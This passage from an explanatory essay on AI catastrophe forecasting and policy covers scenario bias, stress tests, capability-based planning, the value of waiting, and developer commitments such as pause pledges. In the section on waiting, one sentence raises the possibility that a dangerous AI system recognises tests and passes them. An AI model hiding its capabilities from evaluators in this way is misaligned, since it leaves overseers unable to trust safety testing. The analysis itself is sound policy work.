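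Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can also inflate experts' probability estimates. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists worked through scenarios for the future of Canada, including Quebec's secession, and of Japan. As they imagined each outcome in more detail, they gave it a higher probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view, usually the better forecasters, were the most affected because they could find something plausible in nearly every story.

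The probabilities of a story's successive details multiply, as they do in Carlsmith's chain of premises. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals of the AI in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. If these two judgements are independent, the chance of both is less than 10%, even if everything earlier in the story comes true.

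A reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because one story about it is improbable. Every exact history of the next five years is improbable, including the uneventful ones. Lifland points out that a writer who always chose the most likely event would describe a future that was too normal. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of occurring each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that none occurs, but the chance of at least one in two years is 52%.

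Forecasters can reduce the distortion by writing down their probabilities before they read a scenario, working through calm futures in as much detail as disastrous ones, and checking that the probabilities add up to 100%. *AI 2027* includes a second ending for a related reason, to avoid making its forecast seem more certain than it was.

### Testing whether a system would cope

Planners can avoid much of this problem by assuming that a shock has happened and working out what follows. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a recession worse than most economists expected, and found that ten of them would need about $75 billion more capital in total. That result did not depend on how likely the recession was. Like other evidence of fragility, a stress test helps to estimate what would follow a shock but not P(shock), so it can't show by itself whether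 a safeguard is worth its price.

Governments usually start from likelihood instead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) describes the limits of this approach in Britain, whose national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. The LEAP experts' estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 works out to about 0.07% a year, nearly 70 times that minimum. But the national risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible sudden emergency.

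Ranking a risk correctly doesn't guarantee the right preparations. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for a pandemic, but its plans did not allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

Mengesha and colleagues propose planning around what a government must be able to do. They collect scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. This guards against focusing too much on one type of threat. For example, of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism.

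For each scenario, they then ask whether each capability, such as shutting down a deployed model, would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. In a pilot they rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of those 13 in advance. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, so a government might be able to start with it before deciding how much risk to accept.

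Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. These results are illustrative, since the research team did the rating itself and no capability received more than two ratings. The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Every scenario counts equally, so adding five similar cyberattack scenarios would make defences against cyberattacks look more valuable.

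### When many AI services fail at once

An example with invented numbers shows how such a test works. A government must decide what fallbacks to require of food distributors. In one region, all the distributors use AI services to choose which goods go to which shops, and the services all run on the same model. One morning, a faulty update makes the model issue plausible but wrong instructions.

Nothing crashes, so people take a day to notice, and during that day no useful deliveries arrive. Staff then plan by telephone and spreadsheet, and manage 40% of normal deliveries. Engineers need six days to restore an earlier version and check it. The region began with six days' food. If S is the stock in days, D the days before detection and f the share of deliveries that the fallback provides, food runs out after

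D + (S − D)/(1 − f) days

which here is 1 + 5/0.6 = 9.3 days. The engineers finish on day 7.

| Case | Food runs out | Repair finished |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Day 9.3 | Day 7 |
| Detection takes three days | Day 8 | Day 9 |
| Fallback provides only 20% of deliveries | Day 7.25 | Day 7 |
| Engineers' own tools need the failed model, so repair takes 14 days | Day 9.3 | Day 15 |
| Same slow repair, but fallback provides 70% | Day 17.7 | Day 15 |

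Recovery starts to fail when food runs out before repairs are finished. Hungry drivers and engineers stop coming to work, which reduces deliveries and delays repairs further. Even then, the disruption would be irreversible only if other regions could not help and something kept blocking repairs.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking who would detect a failure, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. In this example, officials might discover that nobody has the authority to order distributors to ignore the AI's instructions. If it took two days to find someone who did, the effect would be the same as detecting the fault two days late, and food would run out a day before the repair was finished. The government could also watch for early signs, such as distributors moving to a shared model or doing worse in yearly drills without AI. If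 staff managed only 20% of normal deliveries in a drill, officials would know that the region's margin had shrunk from more than two days to six hours.

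## How should decisions allow for a disputed risk of irreversible harm?

A yearly drill in which a food distributor operates without AI costs the company little, so a government can require one without settling how likely a failure is. It would cost far more to stop companies from training more powerful models, or from publishing models that anyone can download and modify. A government considering such measures has to decide how much weight to give forecasts of catastrophe.

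### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these probabilities no weight in policy. They start from a principle of legitimacy, that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict open models should therefore explain to the people harmed by the restriction where the probability behind it came from. They don't object to forecasting for research or to help private companies.

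Because of the reference class problem, a forecaster cannot base the explanation on past cases when an event has no close precedent. A good enough theory can replace them. For example, Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he had deduced that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much less reliable than those behind asteroid forecasts, and the estimates do not show whether people would lose control. Carlsmith's chain of premises does cover loss of control, but each probability in it is a judgement.

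Forecasters are left with only personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the written reasons on both sides read like the speculation of ordinary people.

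Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records could show whose judgement to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answer different questions, showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

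This is too pessimistic about tournaments. When both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Almost all the useful evidence comes from events with a true chance below 1%, so roughly 1,000 questions would be enough if they were all about such events. Researchers could therefore identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They still couldn't show that skill at forecasting other unlikely events carries over to AI, which is the harder part of the objection to answer.

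Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up. A forecaster who gives equal weight to probabilities of 1 in a million and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%, although the forecaster's "true belief" may feel much lower. But a government that weighs probabilities against losses needs the mean, so this effect does not distort the estimate for that purpose.

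### Choices imply probabilities

A government that refuses to use a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 10,000, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is in effect assuming that the chance is lower. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that when doing nothing is just one option among others, decision makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because they have nothing better.

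This is a good answer to the complaint about method, but only a partial answer to the one about legitimacy. Both people who lose business because of a restriction and people endangered by its absence can still demand an explanation. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that uncertainty affects arguments against restriction as well as arguments for it. The essay asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event.

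Rough estimates can also rank risks whose probabilities differ greatly. An asteroid at least 1 km across has about a 0.015% chance of striking by 2100. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, so AI would remain the larger risk even if their figure were 100 times too high. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, which is too close to their AI estimate to justify ranking AI below nuclear weapons.

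To choose a policy, a government needs to know both how large a risk is and how much a measure would reduce it. Another reader pointed out that people who forecast AI doom rarely say what precautions they assume. The biosecurity survey described earlier is more useful because its experts estimated the risk both with and without specific safeguards.

### Big bang, low bar

Price, a philosopher, sums up a familiar rule of safety: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering. He argues that the editors needed to be extremely confident that the worried scientists were wrong before dismissing such a danger, and that they lacked the expertise to be that confident.

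Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Each accepts more of the less harmful mistake. Price wants the public to treat AI risk as an emergency room would. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, much as a court puts it on the prosecution. Which model fits depends on the measure, since asking a company to run more tests resembles admitting a patient for observation, while a permanent ban is closer to a conviction.

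Critics can raise the obvious objection that the rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always describe a disaster terrible enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price finds the objection reasonable but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works against anyone who accepts even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but it can't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those figures.

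A government can use the low bar to decide which dangers to investigate, but not how to respond to them. The bar applies equally to dangers that a restriction might create.

### If the loss has no limit

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. As with the power laws described earlier, a heavy enough tail makes the expected loss infinite. For example, if each tenfold increase in a disaster's severity makes it only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before.

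Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, explains why such a heavy tail may be hard to rule out. People have little data on extreme events, so they are unsure of the probabilities, and that uncertainty makes the tail heavier. For example, if an analyst with ten observations from a bell curve treats their average and spread as exact, an outcome at least five standard deviations above the average has a 1 in 3.5 million chance. Allowing for error in both estimates raises this to about 1 in 2,000.

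Weitzman combined such a tail with a standard economic formula in which losing all consumption is infinitely bad. The expected loss is then infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid the risk. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The formula is the weak point. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula, people should pay that even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰, and no society behaves this way. Nordhaus adds that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, an infinite expected loss from them would be no reason to spend anything.

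Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the first criticism but not the second. He extended the theorem to include policies and found that it can still hold. Even if the theorem holds, an infinite loss cannot guide a decision when every option carries some chance of it. If both building advanced AI and abandoning it might lead to permanent ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing their expected losses doesn't show which is better.

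Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. An analyst can remove it by setting a maximum loss, but the answer then depends on that maximum. If it is $100 trillion, the $10 billion measure is worth buying when the risk is above 1 in 10,000. Making the maximum 100 times higher lowers that threshold to 1 in a million. Weitzman wanted economists to show policymakers this sensitivity instead of leaving out the extremes. For AI, the assumed maximum loss may therefore matter as much as the forecast probability, though only the probability gets much public attention.

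### The value of waiting

Irreversibility affects decisions even when losses are limited. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth paying to postpone an irreversible step. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a country deciding whether to clear a forest. If the country waits, it can still clear the forest next year, and it keeps the option of changing its mind if scientists find something valuable there. The value of the information gained by waiting is called quasi-option value.

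Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful AI system. The units in the table are arbitrary.

| Decision | If the system is safe (98%) | If it is dangerous (2%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, harm irreversible | +10 | −300 | 3.8 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then act only if safe | +8 | −2 | 7.8 |
| Act now, harm can be undone | +10 | −10 | 9.6 |

Acting now has a positive expected result, so it is better than never acting. Waiting is better still, because it gives up 2 but avoids a 2% chance of losing 300, an average loss of 0.02 × 300 = 6. If the government could undo the harm and end up only 10 worse off, waiting would avoid an average loss of just 0.2, and acting now would be better.

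In general, if p is the chance of danger, L the loss and c the cost of waiting, waiting beats acting now when

p × L > c

In this example, waiting is the better choice if the risk of irreversible harm is above 0.67%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 5% would both recommend waiting, so the government doesn't need to settle their dispute.

The example assumes that waiting reveals whether a system is dangerous. If tests during the wait catch only some dangerous systems, they must catch more than a third of them to justify the delay. If the tests also permanently block a fifth of safe systems by mistake, they must catch about two thirds of the dangerous ones. A sudden loss of control might come without warning, and a dangerous system that recognises tests could pass them. OECD states that delay has no benefit if nothing can resolve the ignorance. The wait is better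 spent developing better tests than watching for trouble.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. People may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, or a dictatorship may gain a permanent lead. In the example, waiting is better by 4, so an extra 1.3% chance of losing 300 through delay would cancel the advantage.

Both sides of the AI debate can claim to want to wait, one by postponing AI systems and the other by postponing laws, so it is more useful to compare how hard each step would be to reverse. No company can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, while a legislature can repeal a law, though perhaps slowly. Climate economists had the same problem. Some critics of Weitzman wanted to see how bad warming became before cutting emissions much further, but about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air a century later.

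Finally, another developer may release an equally dangerous system during the delay, in which case waiting lowers the result by 2 without preventing the harm. If the chance of this is q, the expected result of waiting falls to 7.8 − 6q, which is better than acting now only if q is below two thirds. A rule that binds every developer could bring q close to zero, which is a reason for the law on the pace of AI development that Dario Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

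### Rules that need less precise probabilities

Precaution means acting against a serious and possibly irreversible danger before anyone has established how likely it is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down. Anthropic has taken the milder precaution of postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

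The main weakness of precaution is that it can support opposite policies. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, so, like supporters of a pause, he is guarding against a disaster of unknown probability.

Robust decision making is a method for finding an option that does acceptably well across the whole range of disputed estimates. The table shows how it works in the same example.

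| Chance that the system is dangerous | Act now | Wait | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −21 | 7.0 | 0 |

Waiting never scores more than 2 points below the best option, while acting now can score 28 points below it. But the result depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. For example, if a rival is certain to go ahead and the risk is 10%, waiting scores −23, slightly worse than acting now.

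Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, but they add that a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Waiting fails this stricter test because it results in a loss of 2 when there is no danger. Placing independent evaluators inside AI companies is more likely to pass, since they could also find ordinary faults. Anthropic began working with such evaluators in 2026, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry.

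A risk threshold is the highest level of danger that a government or company will accept. Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit for AI. He doesn't say whether the AI limit should apply to each year, each model or all time. Someone also has to judge whether a system meets the threshold. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real rate at about 1 in 100.

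AI companies mostly avoid this problem by setting thresholds for what a model can do, which they can test. They can also change the thresholds. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026), Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to a "critical" level of cyberattack ability. A revision can improve a rule that has worked badly in practice, but if a company makes it just as a limit is about to apply, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has improved the rule or weakened it.

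In a triggered commitment, a developer promises in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. People need to agree on the test and the response, but not on the probability of disaster. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy matched levels of AI ability with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause.

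A company's promise to pause AI development is weakest when keeping it would do the company the most harm. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with more flexible responses. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken promise.

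In November Anthropic made a smaller commitment with a simpler trigger. Whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Whether even the longer delay would help depends on how much researchers could learn during each wait and whether other companies waited too.
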